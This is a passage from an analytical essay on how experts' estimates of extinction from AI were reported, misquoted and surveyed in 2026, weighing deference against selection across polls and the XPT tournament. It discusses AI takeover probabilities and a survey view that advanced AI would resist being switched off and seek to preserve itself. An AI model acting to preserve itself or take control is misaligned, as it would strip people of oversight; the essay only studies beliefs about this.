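Nolan made a less obvious change by calling the 10% from the 2022 survey close to Hubinger's figure. The survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment, while Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years. A researcher could consistently answer 10% to the survey question and put the chance of Hubinger's outcome at 1%.

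*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented Christiano as backing Coxon. Christiano had written about permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". He shares much of Coxon's concern, but his figures of 4% and 15% are not estimates of extinction.

An estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already changed in a similar way. In July 2023 he put the risk that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", as Fortune (2023) reported. In a podcast interview that autumn he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, including through people misusing AI or conflicts AI might cause between people. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance, with no deadline, of things going "really,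 really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

Reporters interpreted this in different ways. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to cover threats to society as well as existential risks, while Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) described it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It cited the Axios article, which doesn't give that time frame.

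Amodei's answer was vaguer than the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's reading still has some basis, because the question was about p(doom), which Axios had explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. The institute then contrasted his 25% with its own expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population. Amodei therefore appears to give a far higher probability to a far more extreme event, partly because the institute reworded his answer. The institute specialises in forecasts, yet it added an event and a deadline to the quotation, so readers who compare extinction figures should check the original wording of each.

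Some errors exaggerate the danger and others understate it. Treating Ord's figure as a chance of extinction would overstate that chance, while still quoting Carlsmith's 5% understates how worried he became. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) kept Amodei's broader meaning by reporting a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", and warned that people use "doom" to mean different things.

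### New beliefs or old ones

If dozens of people express the same fear within two days, they may have influenced each other, or they may have held the fear for years and only now decided to speak. In the second case, they may have been engaged in what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, which is misrepresenting one's private wants or beliefs because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

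Five researchers could all privately put the risk of extinction above 10% but differ in how many colleagues must say so before they will. If the first needs none, the second one, the third two, and so on, then all five soon speak. But if the second also needs two, only the first speaks. An observer would then count one worried researcher instead of five, even though their private beliefs are the same in both cases.

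The lab researchers' behaviour in September fits this account fairly well. Hubinger could hardly have formed a considered view of extinction in under an hour and a half, and he wrote as if confirming what he and his colleagues already thought. Turner said it had been his job to think about how to prevent such an outcome. Axios reported that its journalists had been speaking for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who had sounded increasingly frightened. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Many employees had also signed the July letter calling for slower development, though signing it didn't require believing in a 10% chance of extinction.

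Most of this evidence comes from people's own accounts of what they and their colleagues believed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees shared his views, but wasn't sure they were a majority. Colleagues who disagreed had less reason to join the discussion, and the employees who did join probably talk mostly to people like themselves. An anonymous survey of the same employees from August would be much better evidence.

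People may also hide low estimates. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, said a "religious energy" distorts judgment at the leading companies, especially Anthropic. If he is right, an Anthropic employee could feel pressure to sound calm to journalists and worried to colleagues. The private remarks Coxon heard would then be a better, though imperfect, guide to employees' views than the press interviews.

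Financial motives could also push in either direction. Some critics suspected that Anthropic's staff were advertising the power of its products before it sold shares to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Coxon as saying that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This makes it harder to explain his warning as marketing, though it doesn't show where his beliefs came from.

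The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Coxon's concern about AI came from effective altruism. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), a hostile account that relies partly on second-hand information, he traced Coxon's links to the movement back to 2021 and 2022, before his jobs at the AI companies. A scholarship or fellowship doesn't prove what its holder believed. But if Goertzel is right, Coxon didn't get his concern from colleagues at Anthropic, and he may have chosen to work there partly because of it. His account of what those colleagues say in private could still be accurate, but his own belief would not be a separate conclusion he reached after seeing the technology from the inside. Someone can keep a borrowed belief private for years, so disclosing it later doesn't rule out deference.

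Outside the companies, many people were hearing these estimates for the first time. In a 1999 article, Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how alarm can spread through the public in what they called availability cascades. People judge a danger to be more likely when they can easily recall examples or mentions of it. The more often they hear a claim, the more plausible it seems and the more they repeat it. Some repeat it because so many people appear to believe it, and others because they want to seem concerned. Activists or officials can start the process deliberately by drawing attention to a case.

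Coxon's thread had 70 million views by the next evening's PBS broadcast and more than 150 million a day later, according to Forlini (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* was one of many articles with Hubinger's figure in the headline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) supported the figure with older estimates from Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk. Those estimates are good evidence that Hubinger's concern wasn't new, but a reader who had just learned of all four might well have thought there was four times as much evidence for the risk.

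Lambert compared public opinion to damp ground that had dried out over the year, so a resignation that would once have gone unnoticed started a fire. AI companies were already unpopular for other reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Fortune (2026), 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly and 77% worried about electricity prices. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Lambert suspected that Coxon had asked advocacy groups to share the thread, which Lambert considered normal practice, and thought nobody had expected it to spread so widely.

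An availability cascade can spread true warnings as well as false ones. Kuran and Sunstein worried that alarm comes to depend on how often people hear about a danger, whatever the evidence for it. The number of views therefore isn't evidence about the risk. If a later poll finds that more of the public fears extinction from AI, the respondents shouldn't count as more people who have looked into the matter and come to agree with Hubinger.

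### The shorter timelines of November

Two months later, several forecasters announced within days of each other that they expected advanced AI sooner than before. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the writer with the shortest timeline had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

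Christiano's estimates also became more alarming. In an interview published on 16 November, he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slowed down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In September he had put the risk of loss of control over a year at 4%, so his estimate had more than doubled if he meant roughly the same event both times.

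Christiano's new figure is also 10%, but it covers a far shorter period than Ord's or Hubinger's. The table's last column spreads each risk evenly over its period, only to make the figures comparable.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: about 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | About 0.1% |
| Hubinger, September 2026: more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 1% |
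| Christiano, November 2026: about 10% | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |

Listing these as three experts who agree on 10% hides a hundredfold difference in yearly risk. The difference would look smaller if they were estimating the same event, since a takeover need not kill everyone. The experts probably didn't copy the number from one another, because they attach it to such different claims.

Shorter timelines raise any extinction estimate that has a deadline, even if nobody becomes more pessimistic about controlling AI. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her ten-year extinction estimate is 10%. If she raises the chance of arrival to 80% and keeps the other figure at 20%, her estimate becomes 16%. A single piece of news about AI progress could raise a whole community's extinction estimates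 together this way.

The November forecasts may have moved together for that reason, since AI had made rapid progress during the year and forecasters who follow the field closely should all respond to it. But the forecasters also follow each other. Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, were among the people whom respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey deferred to most on timelines. If others shorten their timelines after these two do, the timing alone won't show whether they are responding to the same news or deferring to the two men.

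The reasons people give are more informative. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström wrote that recent events had already led him to shorten his timelines, and that Christiano's interview pushed him further in that direction. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he says that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" because Christiano is among the most respected and qualified researchers in AI safety. Häggström is therefore open that part of the change is deference. He also repeats some of Christiano's arguments, which readers can judge without relying on Christiano's reputation. One is that poor security at the AI companies would let foreign governments steal their most advanced models.

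The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. Other forecasters can reasonably use the same estimate without deferring to anyone, but if it is too high, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction. To judge how much evidence the November revisions provide together, one would have to check how the project made that estimate and whether Sentinel and the others had any evidence that didn't depend on it.

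## Surveys inside and outside the concerned community

The researchers who gave figures in the autumn of 2026 volunteered them, and reporters selected which researchers to quote. Surveys also reach people who would never publish an estimate, so they allow a comparison between people at the centre of the concerned community and AI researchers who have little contact with it. If concern came mainly from deference to a few people, estimates should be similar to one another at the centre and close to zero among the researchers with little contact.

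### Fifty-nine leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk work. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

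The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. Attendees also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, while another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. The chances of disempowerment and extinction can differ widely. One researcher who commented on the results put an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction.

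Even allowing for such differences, the answers are too spread out for everyone to have copied one number. Suppose each attendee's answer was a weighted average of her own impression and an admired colleague's figure of 25%. Her own impression must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits the weight she can have given the colleague's figure. Someone who answered 5% gave it a weight of at most 20%, because 0.2 × 25% is already 5%. Someone who answered 95% gave it at most about 7%, and the nine of the 59 who answered 70% or more gave it at most 40%.

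This calculation doesn't limit how much people near the middle could have deferred, since they could have copied 25% outright. It also doesn't rule out deference to different people, since someone at 95% could be following Yudkowsky almost completely.

Public estimates from individual insiders vary just as much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

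The attendees agreed much more about timing. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and asked when there would be a 50% chance of it. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question about full automation, and the middle half of their answers ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120.

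The attendees had seen over two more years of AI progress and faced an easier definition, which may explain some of the difference. But Clarke's 2022 survey found that many people deferred to the same few sources on timelines, so shared deference more plausibly explains the agreement on dates than it explains anything in the risk estimates.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If persuasion bias had lined up attendees' opinions along a single spectrum, the correlation should have been stronger. It might also be stronger in a group whose timelines differed more.

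### The echo-chamber objection

Kulveit thought the organisers had produced some of the agreement themselves. By his account, they invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by some of the most central figures associated with those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers believe. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

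One of the organisers replied that some leaning was fair at an event about existential risk. Some popular memos and talks had stressed the danger of people using AI to seize power. But the organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and the organiser thought, without full data, that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Comparing the answers of people who had and hadn't read them would give some idea of their effect.

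Another commenter thought the reply had missed Kulveit's point, because several other groups also care about extinction. The commenter listed the circles around MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning and Anthropic, plus researchers who study interactions among many AI systems and human institutions. An attendee thought about half of these five groups were decently represented.

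The memos probably affected views about priorities more than extinction estimates. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled takeovers by people, the danger the popular memos had stressed. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

The choice of whom to invite matters more for p(doom), but the direction of the bias isn't clear. Inviting more people from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the median, and inviting more academics would probably have lowered it. The survey can't show how worried people would be if they had studied the subject without becoming leaders in it.

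### Authors at AI conferences

AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 survey behind the "half of AI researchers" slogan, surveys a much larger group that is more distant from the concerned community. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked about outcomes such as extinction using four wordings, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

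Critics doubted that these respondents were typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised concerns about AI Impacts' links to effective altruism and how it framed its questions. Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted took part. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't respond thought the risk negligible, 6% to 8% of those contacted would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

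That case is very unlikely. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. AI safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

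Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as the whole group's. They are very unlikely to have spent years absorbing the community's views, so the 5% doesn't depend on community members taking the survey.

But people who have hardly thought about a question also have little evidence to offer, and they may say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how one asks for them. In a test with the general public connected to the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the questioners asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public, but perhaps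 not to estimating the risk of extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a similar survey of researchers that found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

Merely asking about extinction may also make it seem more pressing. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their answers differed greatly from those in surveys about extinction. The findings are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. The London survey also had a lower response rate, about 4% according to AI Impacts.

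Conference authors are a selected group too. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could bias researchers' estimates downwards, since someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason not to build it. Knowing how hard the technical problems are could push their estimates up instead.

### Whether publicity raised the estimates

AI Impacts has repeated its questions almost word for word, so its results also allow a rough test of how exposure to warnings about AI affects researchers' estimates. AI risk was still fairly obscure when researchers answered in 2022. By the next survey, fourteen months later according to AI Impacts, ChatGPT had come out, Hinton had left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of researchers and company heads had signed a statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If hearing respected people voice alarm is enough to alarm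 researchers, the 2023 estimates should have been higher than those from 2022.

| Outcome in the question | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment because people fail to control AI | 10% | 10% |

The first of these medians had also been 5% in 2016.

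The same researchers did respond to news about what AI could do. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. That shift is hard to explain if they ignored the subject for a year. They seem to have concluded that powerful AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous.

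This is weak evidence against the idea that publicity alone produces concern. The median doesn't change when someone goes from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 40%, and people who answer in round numbers may not change their answers. AI Impacts also expanded from two publication venues to six between the surveys, so it surveyed a somewhat different population. Researchers had also heard from prominent sceptics as well as from Hinton.

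The results of the 2024 survey appeared only in September 2026. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

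Whether that is a rise depends on the wording of the question, which Alexander doesn't specify. In 2023, 51% of those who received the question about failing to control AI gave at least 10%. If "over half" refers to that question, opinion may hardly have changed, but if it refers to the one about AI advances in general, the median at least doubled, from 5% to 10% or more. Even if estimates did rise, the cause would be unclear, because AI improved a great deal over the same period.

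Alexander uses the survey to answer people who think AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so the survey is good evidence against that theory. It is weaker evidence that respondents formed their views independently of the concerned experts, whose warnings anyone in the field could have read by 2024. Alexander also guesses that researchers would give higher estimates now.

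The respondents had all answered well before the alarm of September 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a more recent survey, which found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone can favour such a policy because of cyberattacks or unemployment while thinking extinction very unlikely.

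### Panels of forecasting experts

AI Impacts' respondents answer a single survey that takes about 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute has a smaller panel, LEAP, that forecasts regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of all people die within five years. The institute reported median forecasts of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

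These figures are far lower than the summit's 25%, but the two groups were judging different events. Suppose someone thinks there is a 4% chance that AI kills most of humanity this century and a 20% chance that people survive but permanently lose power. She would answer 24% at the summit and 4% on the panel. The panel's event also includes disasters far short of extinction, so its members' estimates for extinction alone should be even lower.

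The panel's event matches one from the XPT, where superforecasters in 2022 gave a median probability of 2.13% to an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100. The LEAP experts' 5% is a little over twice that. The XPT's expert and superforecaster estimates for extinction itself differed by a factor of eight.

Experts' risk estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by then. The experts' median for the risk by 2100 is 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. The panel answered about five months before several forecasting groups shortened their timelines in November. Someone who accepts the new timelines should give the 10% more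 weight than the 2%, which would bring the outside experts' estimates closer to those of the concerned experts.

The panel's experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, so their low figures for global catastrophe don't come from dismissing AI risks in general. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

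Another group of experts gave more alarming answers in a late 2025 study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, and for 18 of the risks they saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" could mean $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, far fewer than the roughly 800 million people who make up a tenth of the world's population.

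The study used the Delphi method, in which experts normally answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This can correct careless mistakes, but it also makes the final answers less independent than those of people who never saw each other's ratings, even if none of the experts belongs to a social movement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys are sensitive to wording and to who takes part. Surveys of outside experts can give a probability of either 0.3% or more than 10% by 2030, depending on the event and the panel. The choice of experts and question can therefore make the gap between insiders and outside experts look very large or quite small.

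### Familiarity with the arguments

These results don't explain why insiders are more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some of his own LinkedIn contacts, and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

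The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that would be hard to control and would develop a drive to preserve itself.

These clusters are weak evidence of copying, because the beliefs in each one support one another. Someone who thinks people can always switch an AI off could reasonably conclude, without copying anyone, that the danger is exaggerated.

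Agreement on unrelated questions would be a better sign of persuasion bias, and Field's results contain one possible example. He asked respondents how strongly they agreed that some AIs, now or in future, might have a welfare that people should care about. This is logically separate from whether AI is dangerous, yet safety researchers averaged 4.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. But a fellowship that attracts people interested in moral philosophy would produce the same pattern. The safety group also had no more than about ten members, so a few unusual people could account for the difference. The statement about AI welfare also wasn't among those with the strongest correlations across the whole sample.

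The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the academics, 70% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better.

His conclusion assumes that learning the concepts makes people worry, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish this from deference to admired colleagues or from already worried people choosing to read about the subject.

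One concept Field used to measure familiarity with the arguments was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Someone who knows the term well has probably spent time reading what the community writes, so the measure partly reflects contact with the people who make the arguments.

Concern didn't simply follow from familiarity, either. About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although most didn't know the theory. AI Impacts also found the usual 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the matter.

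### An hour with the argument

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, about 35 minutes of conversation in which Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. The 89 people who answered both before and after the event chose among seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 50% to 57%.

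The change was largest among those who had known least.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern whether people were learning from the arguments or deferring to the speaker. The arguments are new only to beginners, who also have the least reason to trust their own judgment over a speaker's. The decline among experts amounts to two people and could easily be chance.

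Beginners also gained the most confidence, with their average rising by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 overall. That is a large increase for one hour, and people in the laboratory studies also grew more confident after seeing others' estimates, without becoming more accurate as a group.

The event's most surprising result came before the talk, when Kestin and Soares, unlike Field, found no significant relationship between attendees' familiarity and concern. Afterwards, those with less previous exposure gave higher estimates than those with more. If repeated contact with the community steadily raised people's estimates, the most familiar attendees should have arrived with the highest ones.

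The audience was unusual, however. People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are often worried already, and this audience's median extinction estimate on arrival was about ten times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Unconcerned beginners mostly stayed away, which could hide a relationship between familiarity and concern that exists in the general population. Some attendees may have felt they should report more worry after the talk, even anonymously. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write the study.

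Having a second group hear the same arguments from a stranger would show how much of the shift in estimates came from the speaker's reputation. The experiment aaron_mai proposed is similar.

### What selection alone could produce

The insiders' estimates are several times higher than the conference authors', but a community can produce such a gap without changing anybody's mind. On AI Impacts' 2023 question about AI advances in general, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The less worried half of the respondents must therefore have averaged somewhere between 0% and 5%. That fixes the average of the more worried half within a few points:

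2 × 16.2% − 5% = 27.4%

2 × 16.2% − 0% = 32.4%

The summit attendees' mean was 34%. So if the community had recruited the more worried half of ordinary AI researchers, and they had never discussed the subject again, its mean would be close to that and its lowest answer would be about 5%, as it was at the summit.

The match is partly luck, because the surveys were more than two years apart, the summit's question covered all causes, and many attendees have never published at an AI conference. Deference could also produce the same figures, if people joined the community at 10% and moved to 30% under their colleagues' influence. But selection would make insiders' estimates about as high, so critics can't treat high estimates as evidence of deference.

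Deference among insiders also can't explain why AI researchers who have hardly thought about the subject give a median estimate of 5%, more than ten times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. Some of the difference arises because the researchers' estimate includes disempowerment, and some may come from careless use of small percentages. The rest is a disagreement between superforecasters and people who are mostly outside the concerned community.

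Training programmes such as MATS could collect the missing data on what people thought before they joined. They could ask every applicant for a p(doom), then ask both accepted and rejected applicants again a year later. If accepted applicants moved towards their mentors' estimates and equally well-read rejected applicants did not, deference would be a more likely explanation than selection.

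## What happened when experts and superforecasters argued

Unlike a survey, which records what people think at one moment, the XPT recorded participants' views before and after they talked to others. Its organisers also decided who talked to whom, so it works as a rough experiment on social influence. If members of each group were mainly following one another, discussion within the group should have pulled their estimates together. Meeting a large group that disagreed should then have unsettled anyone who simply went along with the people around them.

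### Four months of discussion

The tournament began with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction, so there can't have been only 80.) Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and 15 in long-run risks to humanity generally. The others worked on nuclear, biological or climate risks.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the organisers put them together in mixed groups. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations and for predicting other participants' answers.

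Suppose three superforecasters start at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and three experts at 1%, 5% and 20%. If the members of each group reinforce one another's views, the superforecasters might all be near 1% after talking among themselves, and the experts near 5%. Neither side would then move much in the mixed groups, because everyone could now point to colleagues who agreed with them.

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates did stay apart, but there is little sign that discussion within each group had first brought its members' views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The institute's full report found very little convergence within teams.

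The forecasts remained extremely spread out. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two that were much lower. The 15 general risk experts agreed more closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten or more.

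How united each group looks depends on whether estimates are compared as ratios or in percentage points. Superforecasters who say one in a million and one in a billion differ by a factor of a thousand, but both think AI won't cause extinction. In percentage points, the superforecasters look fairly united, since half of them were at or below 0.38%, and the AI experts look very divided. The general risk experts' agreement on the ratio scale is partly a result of that scale, because no estimate can be more than ten times as high as 10%. If many people had copied one figure, their answers would cluster around it on either scale, and the AI experts' answers don't.

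Some of the spread in estimates came from carelessness, so that part isn't evidence of independent thought. One participant remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Another forecaster estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future.

Participants were exposed to other people's opinions even when they forecast alone. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme answer they could give without seeming crazy. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's steps, so those estimates would share a framework. But the superforecasters had the same material and gave a median of 0.38%, so the list alone can't explain why the groups differed.

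### Meetups and expertise

The experts had much closer links to effective altruism (EA) than the superforecasters did. About 42% of the experts had been to an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. The organisers had looked for experts partly by contacting organisations in that field.

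This difference in membership could account for the whole gap between the medians. In an extreme case, everyone who had been to a meetup would give a high estimate, and everyone else, expert or superforecaster, would draw their views from the same range. Among 100 experts, the 42 attendees would then give the 42 highest estimates. The median expert would be a non-attendee whose estimate was higher than those of about 86% of non-attendees, while the median superforecaster's would be higher than those of only about 55%. With opinions so spread out, these two medians could easily differ eightfold.

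However, the 42% covers all the experts, and the share among AI experts may have been higher or lower. A fairer test would compare attendees with non-attendees among the AI experts alone. Even then, greater worry among the attendees could come from selection as easily as from influence.

The nuclear forecasts suggest that a gap this large can arise without anything peculiar to the AI community. The experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the difference much more pronounced for AI, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio is only slightly larger. People who choose to study any danger probably take it more seriously than others do. However, some of the nuclear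 experts may have belonged to the same existential-risk circles as the AI experts, which would weaken the comparison somewhat.

### Tired participants and thin discussion

Many participants blamed the conditions for the lack of movement. Superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, and by then posting on the forum was optional. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. Only 39 of the 80 experts completed every stage, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. One participant, Damien Laird, noticed team engagement falling as the tournament went on. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted that they had ever done so in a comment thread.

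People with high estimates weren't always ready to defend them, either. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, had been spending so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype. He was therefore unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. Talking mainly to people who agree can have this effect whether or not they are right. His case also shows that the two groups overlap.

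McCluskey had one success, with a group member who thought it a deep mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and they came to see that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected this person had similar doubts that they never got around to describing. If disagreement rests on many such doubts, resolving one may not change the forecast.

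The dropouts make the result harder to interpret. If the experts who were least sure of their views were also the most likely to leave, those who remained would look more stubborn than experts in general. But superforecasters outnumbered experts by nearly two to one among those who finished, so an expert inclined to side with the majority could have lowered her estimate.

Participants also lost their anonymity after the first stage, when others could often see who had made which forecast. Karger and colleagues now think this may have been a mistake. People find it easier to change their minds in private, when they haven't already committed to a view publicly. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

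### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project that addressed many of these complaints. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants to argue for eight weeks about AI alone. This kind of study is called an adversarial collaboration because opponents work together to find out what divides them.

The sceptics had all given less than a 1% chance of AI extinction in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, to recommend concerned participants, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the people they chose also had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

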